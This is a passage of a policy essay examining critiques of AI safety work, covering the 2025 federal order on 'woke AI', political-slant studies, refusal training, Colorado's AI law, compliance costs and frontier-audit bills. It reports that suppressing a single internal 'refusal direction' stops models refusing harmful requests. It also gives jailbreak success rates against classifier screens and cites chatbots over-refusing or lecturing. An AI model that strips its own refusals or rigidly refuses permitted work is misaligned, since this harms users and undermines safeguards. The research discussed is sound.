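By then the administration had acted on the complaint. On 23 July 2025 Trump signed an order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, directing agencies to buy only large language models that follow two principles. Under "truth-seeking", a model must answer factual questions truthfully, prioritise historical accuracy and scientific inquiry, and acknowledge uncertainty where the evidence is incomplete. Under "ideological neutrality", it must not manipulate answers in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI". Developers may not intentionally encode partisan judgments in a model's answers unless a user asks for them or can readily see them.

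The order requires agencies to include the two principles in new contracts with AI vendors. It gave the White House budget office 120 days to write guidance, and agencies a further 90 days to adopt procedures. If a vendor breaks the principles and fails to fix the problem in a reasonable time, the agency can end the contract and charge the vendor for removing the system. A vendor can meet the neutrality principle by disclosing documents, such as its evaluations or the standing instructions it gives the model. The order does not regulate what companies sell to anyone else, and it says the government should hesitate to do so.

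The order's examples all concern race or sex. They include the Gemini images, a model that refused to celebrate the achievements of white people, and a model that put avoiding "misgendering" above preventing a nuclear apocalypse. The order does not mention biological weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control, so it offers no support for treating work on those dangers as DEI. But at the signing, Trump described the target more loosely as "woke Marxist lunacy", according to Axios' *Trump signs executive order to bar "woke" AI from federal dollars* (2025).

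Critics doubt that the order is neutral. It counts "unconscious bias" and "systemic racism" as part of DEI ideology, although social scientists disagree about how far each exists and a truthful answer might need to discuss them. Brookings, a research institute, contrasted the order with Biden's, which warned that AI could intensify existing inequities and called for accountability to prevent unlawful discrimination.

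The order also requires "truth-seeking," which is about as hard to define as "discrimination" was in 1964, and a vendor can show good faith by handing over documents. If agencies accept the documents without testing the models, the order will produce the same symbolic compliance that Edelman found in personnel departments.

### The return of the moderators

The Dossier, a conservative newsletter, published two essays in 2026 that go further than Sacks by again including the extinction researchers in the charge. In the earlier one, the Dossier granted that some people in the field sincerely want protection against a runaway superintelligence, but argued that they still give "intellectual cover" to censors. When some activists demand an end to AI development, a company that only wants to control what AI can say sounds moderate. This is a better argument than the claim of a common plan, since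 it works even if the two groups are hostile to each other.

Its evidence is thinner. The essay invites readers to ask a chatbot whether it would misgender Caitlyn Jenner, a celebrity and transgender woman, if that were the only way to stop a nuclear apocalypse. It predicts that the chatbot will respond with a lecture. A model that does so has learned a rule of manners too rigidly to weigh it against anything else. That may reveal the politics of whoever taught it the rule. But a researcher who fears extinction would count the answer as a failure of alignment, because it ranks politeness above human survival.

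In its later essay, on the midterm elections and first published in American Greatness, The Dossier described AI safety as the old coalition for content moderation under a new name, and offered the Guardrails Alliance as proof. The group's executive director, Shaunna Thomas, is a progressive organiser who complained in November 2025 that "oligarchs" such as Peter Thiel and Elon Musk had dismantled trust and safety teams. She called for government regulation of AI and praised Europe's approach.

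Thomas fits the description, and the essay is right that some people want to rebuild those teams. But Guardrails had raised $11.7 million, while AI safety groups together had spent $48 million on candidates of both parties, so one director's opinions do not represent all of these groups. The essay accepts that preventing fraud, abuse and unlawful discrimination in AI is legitimate, but objects to the regulators it expects to gain power as a result.

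### How a model learns to refuse

Defenders of safety work often reply that a model's refusals on gender and on pathogens come from different people, with different methods and motives. Critics answer that the same training can produce either kind of refusal.

A new language model has learned to continue text, and will continue a recipe for nerve gas much as it would any other recipe. To change that, a company writes a policy on which requests the model should refuse, answer in part or answer fully. Staff or contractors then write example answers that follow the policy, and the company trains the model to imitate them.

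Next, people compare pairs of answers to the same request and mark the better one. The company uses their choices to train a second system, called a reward model, which gives each answer a score. In the usual method, if answers A and B have scores *r*(A) and *r*(B), the predicted chance that a rater prefers A is

1 / (1 + e^−(*r*(A) − *r*(B))).

If a refusal scores 2 and a helpful answer scores 1, the formula predicts that about 73% of raters will prefer the refusal. Training adjusts the scores until these predictions match what raters chose. The company then has the chatbot answer many requests and adjusts it to produce higher-scoring answers. Some companies replace many of the human raters with an AI that compares answers against written principles. Anthropic described this method in 2022 and called it "constitutional AI".

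The formula used to train a reward model has no term for why raters prefer a response. Suppose raters prefer a refusal when someone asks how to make a virus more contagious, and also when someone asks for an essay against medical transition for minors. The reward model learns from both choices in the same way. The critics are correct on this point, because a company that can train a model to refuse the first request can train it to refuse the second with the same technology.

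Evidence from inside the models supports them too. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi et al., 2024) examined 13 openly available chat models and found in each a single pattern of internal activity that accompanied refusals. Suppressing the pattern largely stopped the model from refusing harmful requests of many kinds, and adding it made the model refuse harmless ones. Later researchers found a more complicated structure than a single pattern, but the experiment suggests how training meant for one subject could affect a model's responses on another. A model trained on too many refusals may start refusing to discuss any delicate subject, which is close to what Raghavan said had happened to Gemini.

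For the most dangerous subjects, though, companies have added a different kind of protection. In January 2025 Anthropic researchers published *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma and colleagues, 2025), which describes separate models that screen what users ask and what the chatbot writes. The researchers listed permitted and forbidden subjects within chemistry and related fields, allowing questions about mustard, for example, but not about mustard gas. They then trained the screening models on many AI-generated examples of both. In a test with 10,000 artificial attempts to trick the chatbot, 86% succeeded without the screens and 4.4% with them. Refusals of ordinary users' requests rose by 0.38 percentage points, which was not statistically significant.

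These results also show that, at least for chemical and biological weapons, a company can count how many attacks get through its screens, which answers the Dossier's complaint that nobody can quantify the guardrails against serious danger. The screens have nothing to do with the chatbot's opinions, and a company could keep them while deleting every rule it has about gender.

In February 2025, OpenAI revised the document that sets out how its models should behave, putting more emphasis on intellectual freedom and telling the models not to avoid controversial topics. In July it activated stricter biological safeguards for its ChatGPT agent because it could not rule out that the system would help a novice cause serious harm. Loosening political restrictions while tightening biological ones would be odd if both served one political programme.

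The claim about separate staff is only partly true. Some of the specialists who test whether models will help with pathogens are biologists with no role in policies on hate speech. But Anthropic's usage policy covers both hateful content and biological weapons, and its Safeguards team helps to write and enforce the whole policy. This arrangement gives progressive employees an opportunity to stretch the term "safety". Critics could check whether they did so by comparing particular rules across successive versions of the policy.

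### Anthropic and the Pentagon

By early 2026, the charge of ideology had extended well beyond DEI to a dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon over military uses of AI. Anthropic had supplied its Claude model to the Defense Department with limits that ruled out domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. The department wanted to use the model for any lawful purpose, and Anthropic refused to remove the limits. In March the administration declared the company a supply chain risk, and Trump ordered the federal government to stop using its products. OpenAI agreed within hours to supply the Pentagon instead.

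*From Oversight to Coercion*, a commentary in Homeland Security Newswire by a philosopher who studies the rule of law, is hostile to the administration and treats the dispute as a continuation of the 2025 order. It argues that the administration made basic protections politically difficult to keep by labelling them "woke", and then presented a supplier's restrictions as an ideological imposition instead of an engineering decision.

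The 2025 order is an awkward basis for attacking these limits, which do not concern race, sex or representation. The order also told the budget office to make exceptions for national security systems where appropriate. The limit on surveillance addresses one of the tech right's own fears. Later in the podcast conversation in which Sacks warned of Orwellian AI, AI was described as "the perfect tool for the government to monitor and control you", according to StationLM's transcript.

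A more serious objection to Anthropic than the charge that it is "woke" is that voters choose a government, Congress and the courts limit what its army may do, and a private company arguably has no business adding limits of its own. Many people who dislike autonomous weapons might accept that. The usual answer is that a supplier may set terms and a customer may go elsewhere, as the Pentagon did the same day. Declaring Anthropic a security risk went well beyond changing suppliers.

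The company was also less rigid than its admirers and critics suggested. During the dispute, it dropped binding commitments from its main safety policy. Homeland Security Newswire noted that American forces were still using Claude to select targets in Iran a week after the official ban.

### Measuring the slant

Researchers have measured in several ways whether the models lean left, which is a separate question from who made them do so. In May 2025, Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall published the largest test of public opinion, *Measuring Perceived Slant in Large Language Models Through User Evaluations*. They put 30 political questions to 24 models from eight companies, then asked about 10,000 Americans to judge the answers, collecting more than 180,000 judgments. On 18 of the questions, respondents thought nearly all the models leaned left. Both Republicans and Democrats perceived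 a left-leaning slant, though Democrats perceived a smaller one. OpenAI's models had the largest perceived slant, about four times that of Google's, which had the smallest. Respondents perceived less slant when the researchers instructed models to be neutral.

The study measures perceived slant, which is what matters to a company trying to keep its customers' trust. It can't show whether an answer was wrong. If the evidence on a question favours one party's position, an accurate answer will look slanted to many readers. The average also depends on which 30 questions were used.

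Companies have begun to publish their own tests. In October 2025 OpenAI reported results from about 500 prompts on 100 topics, with wording that ranged from strongly liberal to strongly conservative. An AI grader looked for faults such as giving the model's own political opinion, covering only one side or dismissing the user's view. The company said that its GPT-5 models showed about 30% less bias than their predecessors, and that strongly worded liberal prompts biased the answers more than strongly worded conservative ones did. It also estimated that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's replies in ordinary use showed any political bias. That figure understates how often answers to political questions are biased, because it counts all replies and most people ask ChatGPT about things like recipes and computer code.

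Anthropic's test, published the following month, used 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 topics. Each pair asked for the same task from opposite sides, such as an essay for a policy and an essay against it. Another copy of Claude judged whether the model answered both requests equally thoroughly and willingly. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was even-handed in 94% of pairs and Claude Opus 4.1 in 95%, compared with 97% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 96% for Grok 4 from Musk's company xAI, 89% for GPT-5 and 66% for Meta's Llama 4. Differences of a point or two mean little because one of the competitors wrote the test and supplied the judge. A model can also treat both sides equally in essays but favour one side when a user asks it a direct question.

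The two kinds of test produce different rankings. Westwood and colleagues found that xAI's models had the second-strongest perceived slant to the left. A later xAI model was among the most even-handed in Anthropic's test. The models and the questions were different, so neither result refutes the other. But the politics of a safety department can't easily explain the Westwood result, since Musk set up xAI partly in opposition to that politics and had promised an alternative to woke AI.

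All of these tests examine finished products, so they can't show at which stage of training a slant appeared. A critic needs to know that to blame safety work for it. Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, compared models' answers with American opinion surveys. Models that had only learned to continue text came closest to people with lower incomes and moderate views. Those trained on human feedback moved towards the views of liberal, educated and wealthier people. This partly supports the critics, because companies teach refusals at the feedback stage. But they also use that stage to teach the model to be helpful, clear and polite, and raters' own opinions may influence all of this training.

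*On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models* (Fulay et al., 2024), a study from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, isolated the effect of training for truthfulness. The researchers trained reward models only to prefer true statements to false ones, using everyday and scientific facts that they had checked for political content. The models still gave higher scores to left-leaning statements, especially on climate, energy and labour unions, and the bias was greater in larger models. The researchers could not fully explain the result, and it doesn't show that the left is right about those subjects. But the slant appeared without any safety policy in the training, so a slant alone is poor evidence of a safety team's politics.

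A more direct test would train two copies of the same base model in the same way, except that one would also be trained on a company's safety examples. If only that copy moved left, that would be evidence for the critics' claim. The experimenters could then repeat the training without the examples about weapons, or without those about identity, to find out which had caused the shift.

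## The claim that AI law creates a permanent compliance industry

A company can quickly rewrite its chatbot's rules if customers dislike them, but a statute is harder to change, and the people who earn a living helping businesses comply with it have a reason to defend it. In November 2024, a week after Trump won the presidential election, Solana's newsletter, Pirate Wires, published Ball's essay *America is Sleepwalking Into a Permanent DEI Bureaucracy That Regulates AI*. Ball warned that a new president would not stop this kind of compliance system from growing around AI. Congress had passed no major AI law since 2020, Ball wrote, but federal guidance and state bills were creating a regulatory regime without Congress.

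### Turning guidance into law

In January 2021 Congress told the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which writes technical standards, to produce a framework for managing the risks of AI. NIST published its AI Risk Management Framework two years later. No business has to follow it, but Ball argued that officials were making it compulsory by referring to it in orders and legislation. Biden's executive order cited it repeatedly, and bills in Virginia, Connecticut and Colorado named it as a standard for businesses that used AI in important decisions. Ball also warned that a president could, without asking Congress, extend the White House budget office's AI rules from federal agencies to contractors and grant recipients, which employ more than 20% of American workers.

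Ball next argued that nobody could ever satisfy the framework. It covers possible harm to individuals, groups, organisations, society, the environment and the planet. It describes one kind of bias as "omnipresent" and says that bias can occur without any intent to discriminate. In Ball's view, a regulator or plaintiff could therefore always find something a business had left undone. While Ball was writing, a privacy group complained to the Federal Trade Commission that OpenAI had, among other things, failed to follow the framework.

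The state bills also required impact assessments. Under the budget office's rules, federal agencies had to repeat theirs periodically and whenever the underlying model changed. Developers update their models every few months, so the work would continue indefinitely. Ball compared the assessments to the environmental reviews that can delay federally funded construction for years. He wrote that regulators, consultants, lawyers and auditors had settled on this remedy before general-purpose chatbots existed, and that their industry "does not turn on a dime".

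The sequence resembles what Edelman described in civil rights law, where specialists decide what a vague rule requires. But Ball wrote that none of these measures concerned "killer robots, or exotic bioweapons". He discussed SB 1047, California's bill on catastrophic risk, only to say that it had drawn attention away from the other measures.

### Checking Ball's reading

The framework contains better evidence for Ball's title than anything he quoted. One of its headings makes "workforce diversity, equity, inclusion, and accessibility" a priority for organisations managing AI risks. In its July 2025 AI plan, which Ball helped write, the Trump administration told NIST to remove the framework's references to DEI. Still, fairness is only one of the seven qualities the framework lists for a trustworthy system. The others include reliability, safety, security and privacy, which an engineer of any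 politics would want.

In Ball's best-known quotation from the framework, "omnipresent" describes human-cognitive bias, meaning the mistakes people make when they interpret a system or its output. For example, a recruiter might trust a score because a computer produced it. Ball quoted the passage correctly, but the summary Pirate Wires printed above his essay applied the word to "systemic bias", which sounds much more political. The summary also wrongly called the framework a budget office memo.

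Ball was less careful with the framework's long list of advocacy groups, environmental groups and others, which he read as a recommendation to consult them all. The list describes outsiders who can inform the people building AI. Elsewhere, the framework warns that trying to eliminate all risk can be counterproductive.

The vagueness matters more once a statute cites the document, as Colorado's did. But Colorado's legislators also accepted the international standard ISO/IEC 42001 or an equivalent, and required a firm's programme to be reasonable for its size and its use of AI. The law applied to "unlawful" differences in treatment or impact, whereas Ball wrote of any differential impact an AI could ever have. Following a recognised framework also gave a firm a defence if the state sued it.

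Ball found word-for-word matches between the state bills and traced their sponsors to a working group convened by the Future of Privacy Forum, a nonprofit whose members include large technology companies. He was right that the sponsors had coordinated, though legislators often share text. ACLU's *Using AI to Make Sense of AI Policy* (2026) describes a method for finding bills that reuse language from model bills. One of those model bills came from Workday, which sells software for hiring and managing staff, so some of the businesses that these laws would regulate help to write them.

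### What happened to Colorado's law

Of the three bills Ball named, only Colorado's became law. According to the law firm Hudson Cook, it covered "high-risk" systems, meaning those that make or substantially influence a "consequential decision" about a person. Such decisions include who gets a job, a loan, a home, insurance, medical care or a place at school. The law would cover a program that ranked job applicants but not an email spam filter.

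Developers of these systems had to take reasonable care to prevent foreseeable discrimination. They also had to give business customers information about a system's training data, limits and testing, and tell the attorney general within 90 days of learning that a system had probably caused discrimination. Businesses using the systems needed a risk-management programme and a yearly impact assessment, and they had to notify the people affected and let them appeal to a human. Only the attorney general could enforce the law.

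Governor Jared Polis signed Colorado's AI Act in May 2024 and asked legislators to amend it before it was due to take effect in February 2026, according to *Colorado's Landmark AI Legislation Would Create Significant Compliance Burden for Employers* by Ray, Argento and colleagues. In August 2025, legislators delayed it until 30 June 2026, partly because of the state's own costs, according to Taft's *Colorado Gives Businesses Breathing Room Before AI Act Takes Effect*. The budget director expected implementation to cost the state between $2.5 million and $5 million a year, and Polis thought it might cost as much as $6 million.

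In May 2026 the legislature replaced the law with SB 26-189, which takes effect on 1 January 2027. Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation* explains that the new law drops the high-risk category and the internal governance duties, and instead requires telling people about automated decisions and offering them meaningful human review. Modulos, a company that sells compliance software, says that litigation froze the original law and that the state never enforced it. By December 2026, no business had been required to complete an impact assessment under the original law, which Ball had feared would be permanent.

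Consultants had found customers anyway. In October 2025 the law firm MMM published *Building Your Colorado AI Act Compliance Project*, a guide to the assessments, tasks and staffing the law would require. Another firm, RIG, offered a one-week "risk check" for $3,500 in *Colorado's AI Law Takes Effect in 45 Days. Is Your Company Ready?* and estimated that 2,000 to 3,000 companies around Denver would need help. If all of them had bought the check, they would have paid a total of $7 million to $10.5 million for advice on a law that never took effect. This supports Ball's claim that an industry forms quickly, but legislators still repealed the rules it depended on.

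Some of the work may return through regulation. In August 2026 Colorado officials proposed rules for the new law, and the law firm Seyfarth warned that businesses might need "significantly more compliance infrastructure than the statutes alone suggest". Law firms have a commercial reason to stress a client's burdens, but Ball would expect officials to add duties after legislators have trimmed them. A violation can cost $20,000, or $50,000 if repeated, according to Chambers' *Artificial Intelligence 2026* (2026), although consumers cannot sue.

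In other states, Ball correctly predicted a large number of bills, but fewer have passed so far than he expected. Future of Privacy Forum's *The State of State AI* (2025) counted 210 state bills that could affect private companies' use or development of AI. By October 2025, eleven of those with a direct effect were law and nine awaited a governor's decision. Crenshaw, of the US Chamber of Commerce, notes that Virginia and New Mexico rejected proposals similar to Colorado's. Texas legislators abandoned the broad bill Ball had warned about and passed one that bans intentional discrimination but does not treat unequal results alone as proof of intent. In March 2026, however, the Free State Foundation (2026) still counted 726 pending bills, including one in Hawaii that would require risk programmes for algorithmic discrimination.

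Impact assessments have also outlasted the politics that Ball blamed for them. Trump's budget office replaced Biden's rules for federal agencies in April 2025 but still required assessments for "high-impact" uses of AI.

### A firm of 50 people and a résumé screener

Suppose a Colorado firm with 50 full-time employees buys software that scores résumés, and its managers interview only the highest-scoring applicants. The 2024 law would have classed this as a high-risk use. If the firm had fewer than 50 employees, it could have skipped most of the required work, namely the risk programme, the impact assessment and the public statement. To qualify, it would have had to use the software as the vendor intended, not train it on its own data, and pass on the vendor's assessment.

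The table shows estimates of the work the firm would have had to do in its first year. The cost is based on an average wage of $56.40 an hour, which California's economists calculated for a mix of office staff, compliance officers and lawyers.

| Duty under the 2024 law | When it arises | Hours | Cost |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Write and run a risk-management policy | While the firm uses the program | 40 | $2,256 |
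| Assess the program's impact | Every year and after a major change | 5 | $282 |
| Check the program for discrimination | Every year | 8 | $451 |
| Notify applicants and publish a statement | When the firm uses the program | 2 | $113 |
| Explain rejections, correct data and hear appeals | After a rejection | 15 | $846 |
| Keep records | Until three years after the last use | 2 | $113 |
| Report discrimination to the attorney general | Within 90 days of finding it | 0 | $0 |
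| **Total** | | **72** | **$4,061** |

The hours for the impact assessment, notices and records come from *Colorado AI Act*, an online guide by a consultant who had worked with more than 20 small businesses. The other hours are assumptions. The estimate for the policy is the least certain, since one firm might adapt a template in a day and another might pay a lawyer for weeks of work. The 15 hours for rejected applicants allow for a standard letter and about a dozen appeals.

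In later years the firm might need about 40 hours, if it spent only ten on revising the policy and left the notices alone. The duties would have continued for as long as it used the program, so Ball was right that they had no end date. But a firm would not create a department for 40 hours of work a year, which is one person's working week. The 2026 law drops the policy, the impact assessment and the yearly discrimination check. On the same assumptions, that leaves 19 hours and about $1,070, before any extra work that the state's rules add.

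The firm's total depends almost entirely on how long an impact assessment takes. The consultant allowed three to five hours. California's economists allowed 120 hours for a comparable risk assessment under the state's privacy rules. Using their figure would raise the firm's total to 187 hours and about $10,500. The economists had consulted people in the industry, while the consultant was selling a service to small firms that might refuse to pay for more.

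### Where the 1,140 hours came from

Critics often cite a much larger number from *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?* (Rinehart, 2025). Rinehart suspected that official estimates were too low, so he asked three chatbots to act as compliance officers and estimate the hours that several rules would require. For California's risk assessment, Claude and Grok predicted 400 to 580 hours in the first year and 150 to 240 in each later year. ChatGPT's first-year range of 90 to 250 hours included the official estimate of 120. If Claude and Grok were right, the Colorado firm's first year of compliance would cost roughly $26,000 to $36,000.

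The figure of 1,140 hours is for a different rule, proposed by Biden's Commerce Department, that would have required companies with the most advanced models or the largest computing clusters to report to it every quarter. Claude estimated 1,140 hours for a company's first year, Grok 380 and ChatGPT 280. The department expected the rule to take 5,000 hours a year in total and to cover no more than 15 companies. Rinehart divided the total by 15 to get an official estimate of 333 hours each. If only five companies had qualified, the same total would have meant 1,000 hours each, close to Claude's estimate.

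Chau's newsletter, From the New World, cited the 1,140 hours and called such laws "jobs programs for lawyers". It then referred to dozens of these regulations applying to tens of thousands of companies. The reporting rule would have applied to a handful of the world's richest AI developers, so the 1,140 hours cannot be multiplied across ordinary businesses.

Asking a chatbot is also a weak way to measure compliance. Its answers are not based on observing people fill in the forms, and the answers for a single rule differed by a factor of four. Rinehart called all the estimates "heroic" and offered the chatbots' answers as a gut check. He had good reason to distrust the official numbers, since a 2018 federal review of 200 paperwork estimates found one that was too low by as much as $270 million and another that was too high by more than 12 million hours.

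Small costs also add up when a rule covers enough businesses. California's economists put the first-year cost of the state's new privacy rules at about $3.4 billion. Cybersecurity audits made up $2 billion of that, and risk assessments and the rules on automated decisions made up about $1 billion. The economists expected the cost of those two parts to fall by at least 70% after the first year. The chatbots' estimates showed a much smaller drop. If those estimates are right, the compliance industry would be larger and last longer than the state predicted.

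Broad definitions can create even more compliance work. *The Hidden Price Tag of California's AI Oversight Bill* (Rinehart, 2025) reported that the State Water Board warned that AB 1018, another California bill on automated decisions, might cover Excel workbooks.

### Laws for a few large developers

State laws on catastrophic risk cover far fewer companies. California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, applies to developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and most of its duties apply only to those with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, review it every year, publish a report with each new model, and regularly send the state a summary of the risks from models they use internally. They must also report a serious safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is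 in imminent danger.

New York's RAISE Act is similar but gives developers 72 hours to report an incident. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* notes that both laws apply only to developers. SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed in 2024, would also have imposed duties on computing providers and auditors. Illinois went further in 2026 with SB 315, which Brookings describes as the first law to require annual third-party audits for large-scale models.

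Two California bills would build up the auditing profession. As introduced in 2025, SB 813 would let the state license private bodies to certify developers who volunteer, and would give certified developers some protection in lawsuits. AB 1405 would create a public register of AI auditors and a way to report their misconduct.

| Law or bill | Who is covered | What triggers a duty | When the duty ends |
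|---|---|---|---|
| Colorado, 2024 (replaced) | Developers and business users of high-risk systems | Use in a consequential decision | When the business stops using the system, apart from record-keeping |
| California SB 53 | Developers of the largest models, with most duties above $500 million in revenue | A new model, an incident or a reporting date | When the developer falls below the thresholds |
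| New York RAISE Act | Large developers of frontier models | A new model or an incident | When the developer falls below the thresholds |
| Illinois SB 315 | Developers of large-scale models | The annual audit | The audit recurs every year |
| California SB 813 (bill) | Developers that volunteer | Seeking certification | When the developer gives up its certificate |
| California AB 1405 (bill) | AI auditors | Offering to carry out an audit the bill covers | When the auditor stops such work |

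None of these laws sets an end date for compliance work, so a critic who objects to permanence itself has reason to dislike them all. They differ in how many businesses have to do the work. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, put the number of American companies at the frontier at five to ten. California's economists expected more than 13,000 businesses to need privacy risk assessments, even in their lowest scenario. Engine, which lobbies for start-ups, conceded in *How 2025 state legislative sessions grew the AI patchwork* that SB 53 would add less cost and uncertainty than SB 1047 would have.

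However, a threshold based on the operations used in training will cover more developers as computing gets cheaper, unless legislators raise it. The same threshold can miss a smaller model with dangerous abilities. Ball and Ramakrishnan pointed to OpenAI's o1-mini, which outperformed larger models on some mathematics and coding tasks but almost certainly fell below SB 1047's limit. They preferred a threshold based on a company's spending on AI research or computing. SB 53's revenue test has a similar effect, since it spares small developers most of the work.

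### Ball and Buchanan ask for audits

Ball spent about five months in the Trump White House in 2025. On 4 May 2026, he and Ben Buchanan, Biden's former AI adviser, published an op-ed in The New York Times (summarised in AI Law Wiki, 2026). They called for tighter export controls on advanced chips and for mandatory safety audits of frontier developers by independent experts under government oversight.

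Ball gave the details on 26 June in *What Should Be Done*, an essay in his newsletter, Hyperdimensional. By then the administration was restricting the release of new models without any published standard, and he complained that nobody knew what a developer had to do to get approval. He proposed that the government license several private bodies, perhaps one for biological risks and another for cyberattacks. These bodies would start by checking whether developers followed their own published safety plans and how developers governed the use of AI to build more powerful AI. He argued that private bodies could pay technical experts more than the government can, and that foreign governments might trust them more than an American agency.

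Auditing AI developers could become long-term work. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes four levels of assurance, ranging from an audit with a fixed end to continuous checks that would work even if a developer tried to deceive the auditor. Some supporters want this work to create a new industry. A commentary in Fortune (2026) praised the FRONTIER Act, a federal bill on audits, because it would create a market in independent verification that would attract engineers, auditors and eventually insurers.

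The Dossier's *The Federal AI Moat* attacked the op-ed. It accused Ball and Buchanan of helping Anthropic capture its own regulation by turning rules that should restrain the company to its advantage. Buchanan advises Anthropic, as the op-ed disclosed, and the op-ed's main example of danger was Anthropic's announcement about its Mythos model. The Dossier argued that large companies could easily absorb the fixed cost of audits, while "a team of seven engineers" could not. It also expected the auditors to come from the companies they would inspect or from groups funded by those companies.

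The conflict of interest is real, and Ball soon had one too. In June he announced that he was joining OpenAI to work on its policy and internal governance, according to Axios' *AI scholar Dean Ball says he's heading to OpenAI* (2026). OpenAI later backed the FRONTIER Act. But Ball dates his first writing on private auditors to about 18 months before the June essay, soon after his attack on the DEI bureaucracy, so the idea cannot have come from the OpenAI job.

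The Dossier's seven engineers would probably escape the heaviest duties in the FRONTIER Act. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the bill in July 2026, after a broader draft (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*). Only developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would need continuing assessment by licensed bodies, according to Amuse on X's *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents*. A larger group of developers would face annual audits.

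Amuse is hostile to much AI safety work, but it credits the sponsors with noticing the danger of concentration. Its objection, which is better than The Dossier's, is that if only three firms qualify as assessors and each appointment takes nine months, a growing company could run out of money while it waits. The bill would have a federal watchdog examine the market every year for shortages and barriers to entry, but its report would not itself add assessors.

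Capture could also make audits too lenient. LawAI's *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* objects to developers choosing the bodies that certify them, and would instead require liability insurance, so that insurers risk their own money when they judge a developer's safety. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, said in an interview that outside testers cannot change a company's behaviour without other tools (Broadband Breakfast, *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior*, 2026). An audit that changes nothing would be symbolic compliance, which a large developer might willingly pay for.

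### Whether Ball contradicted himself

Ball opposed rules that would make thousands of ordinary businesses look for discrimination in their use of AI. That is compatible with his support for audits of a few companies whose systems might help someone build a biological weapon. Ball and Ramakrishnan had already drawn this distinction in 2025, when they argued that the law should cover large frontier developers instead of particular models or uses. They wanted this partly to learn how serious the risks were, since the evidence was uncertain and the companies held most of it.

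Audits also differ in whether an auditor can answer the question asked. A developer's safety plan might promise to test, before release, whether each new model could help someone make biological weapons. An auditor can check whether the developer ran those tests, but nobody could confirm that a business had considered every possible harm to society and the planet. A rule that limited audits to a few large companies and to specific promises would avoid most of what Ball disliked in 2024.

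His proposal goes beyond those limits. He admits that nobody yet knows what an excellent safety plan would contain, and suggests that the auditors might eventually write the standards. Under the FRONTIER Act, licensed assessors would judge whether the largest developers' plans keep catastrophic risk "to an acceptable level", a standard no more precise than much of the NIST framework.

Some of his methods also resemble the ones he attacked. In 2024 he feared that the government would use its contracts to impose voluntary guidance on private business. In 2026 he suggested that the government could buy models only from certified companies, and added that insurers and large customers might avoid uncertified companies even if certification stayed voluntary. He had also been suspicious of a working group that spread similar bills across the states. Yet Fathom, a nonprofit he is affiliated with,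 promotes independent verification through bills and pilots from California to Connecticut, as its representative writes in the Washington Examiner article *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*.

Ball answers that the danger is urgent and that developers are, for now, best placed to write good safety plans. Those reasons may justify the risk of creating a new profession, but the risk remains. If auditors come to write the standards they check, they will have the same power over AI safety that personnel managers gained over civil rights compliance.

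## The claim that company safety departments are for show or obstruct

The auditors Ball wants would check AI companies from outside, but the companies also employ their own safety staff. Some critics say a company's safety department has no power and exists to calm outsiders, which would make it a case of symbolic compliance. Others say it is an internal watchdog that slows engineers down and is never held accountable for the results.

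People often complain both that a safety team is for show and that it obstructs, but these can't both be true of the same team at the same time. A team can slow a product only if it has some power over it, such as the right to approve every release. A team can lose its power, or have power over one product and not another. It can also burden engineers with forms that change no decision, although engineers will only fill them in if somebody with authority makes them.

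Elon Musk seems to think both that company safety departments are for show and that they get in the way. In February 2026 he wrote on X, his social network, that safety was everyone's job at xAI and "not some fake department with no power to assuage the concerns of outsiders". But around December 2025 he had complained to xAI staff about restrictions on the image generator of Grok, the company's chatbot, according to a source quoted by KEYT, a Californian television station. The source said he had been "unhappy about over-censoring" for a long time, so somebody at xAI must have had enough power to impose those restrictions.

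### Ball's case against a separate team

Ball made a more careful argument in May 2024, after OpenAI closed its Superalignment team. In *On AI Alignment and 'Superalignment'*, published in Hyperdimensional, he wrote that organisations doing dangerous engineering are generally safer if they don't rely only on a separate safety team. He argued that such a team works as an internal regulator, so engineers start to treat it as an opponent and stop collaborating with it. Managers who want results then learn to discount its warnings, including the correct ones.

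Ball thought isolation also narrows what a safety team notices. The team works outside most of a complicated system and has far too many dangers to watch, so it may enforce rules while missing a larger problem. He quoted the safety scientist Sidney Dekker, who warns that safety bureaucracies preoccupied with counting violations can turn an ethical responsibility into "a bureaucratic accountability to non-operational people".

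On this account, a safety team may start by obstructing its colleagues and end up powerless because those colleagues stop listening to it. The complaints that safety teams obstruct and that they are for show could then both be true of the same team at different times.

Ball thought alignment was too important to leave to one team, but he did not want less safety work and considered some central oversight essential. He pointed out that OpenAI had no "Supercapabilities" team because making models smarter was everybody's job. He noted that Meta and Google had also moved safety staff into product groups.

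His main example from AI was the images generated by Google's Gemini, which he blamed on work done in the name of safety and ethics. But Google attributed them to mistakes in tuning the product and did not mention an isolated team imposing its rules on the engineers. The mistakes may have occurred in the kind of integrated work that Ball recommends.

### What the shuttle investigations found

Ball relies most heavily on the losses of the space shuttles Challenger in 1986 and Columbia in 2003, each of which killed seven astronauts. He wrote that safety-focused teams had raised concerns about the faults behind the accidents, and that NASA ignored those concerns partly because it treated safety as a separate box to tick. He added that the accidents had other causes.

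Challenger broke apart after a rubber seal, called an O-ring, failed in one of its booster rockets on a cold morning. The night before, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, had advised against launching at such a low temperature. NASA officials challenged the advice, and Thiokol's managers withdrew it. The engineers who gave the warning had worked on the boosters and did not belong to NASA's safety department.

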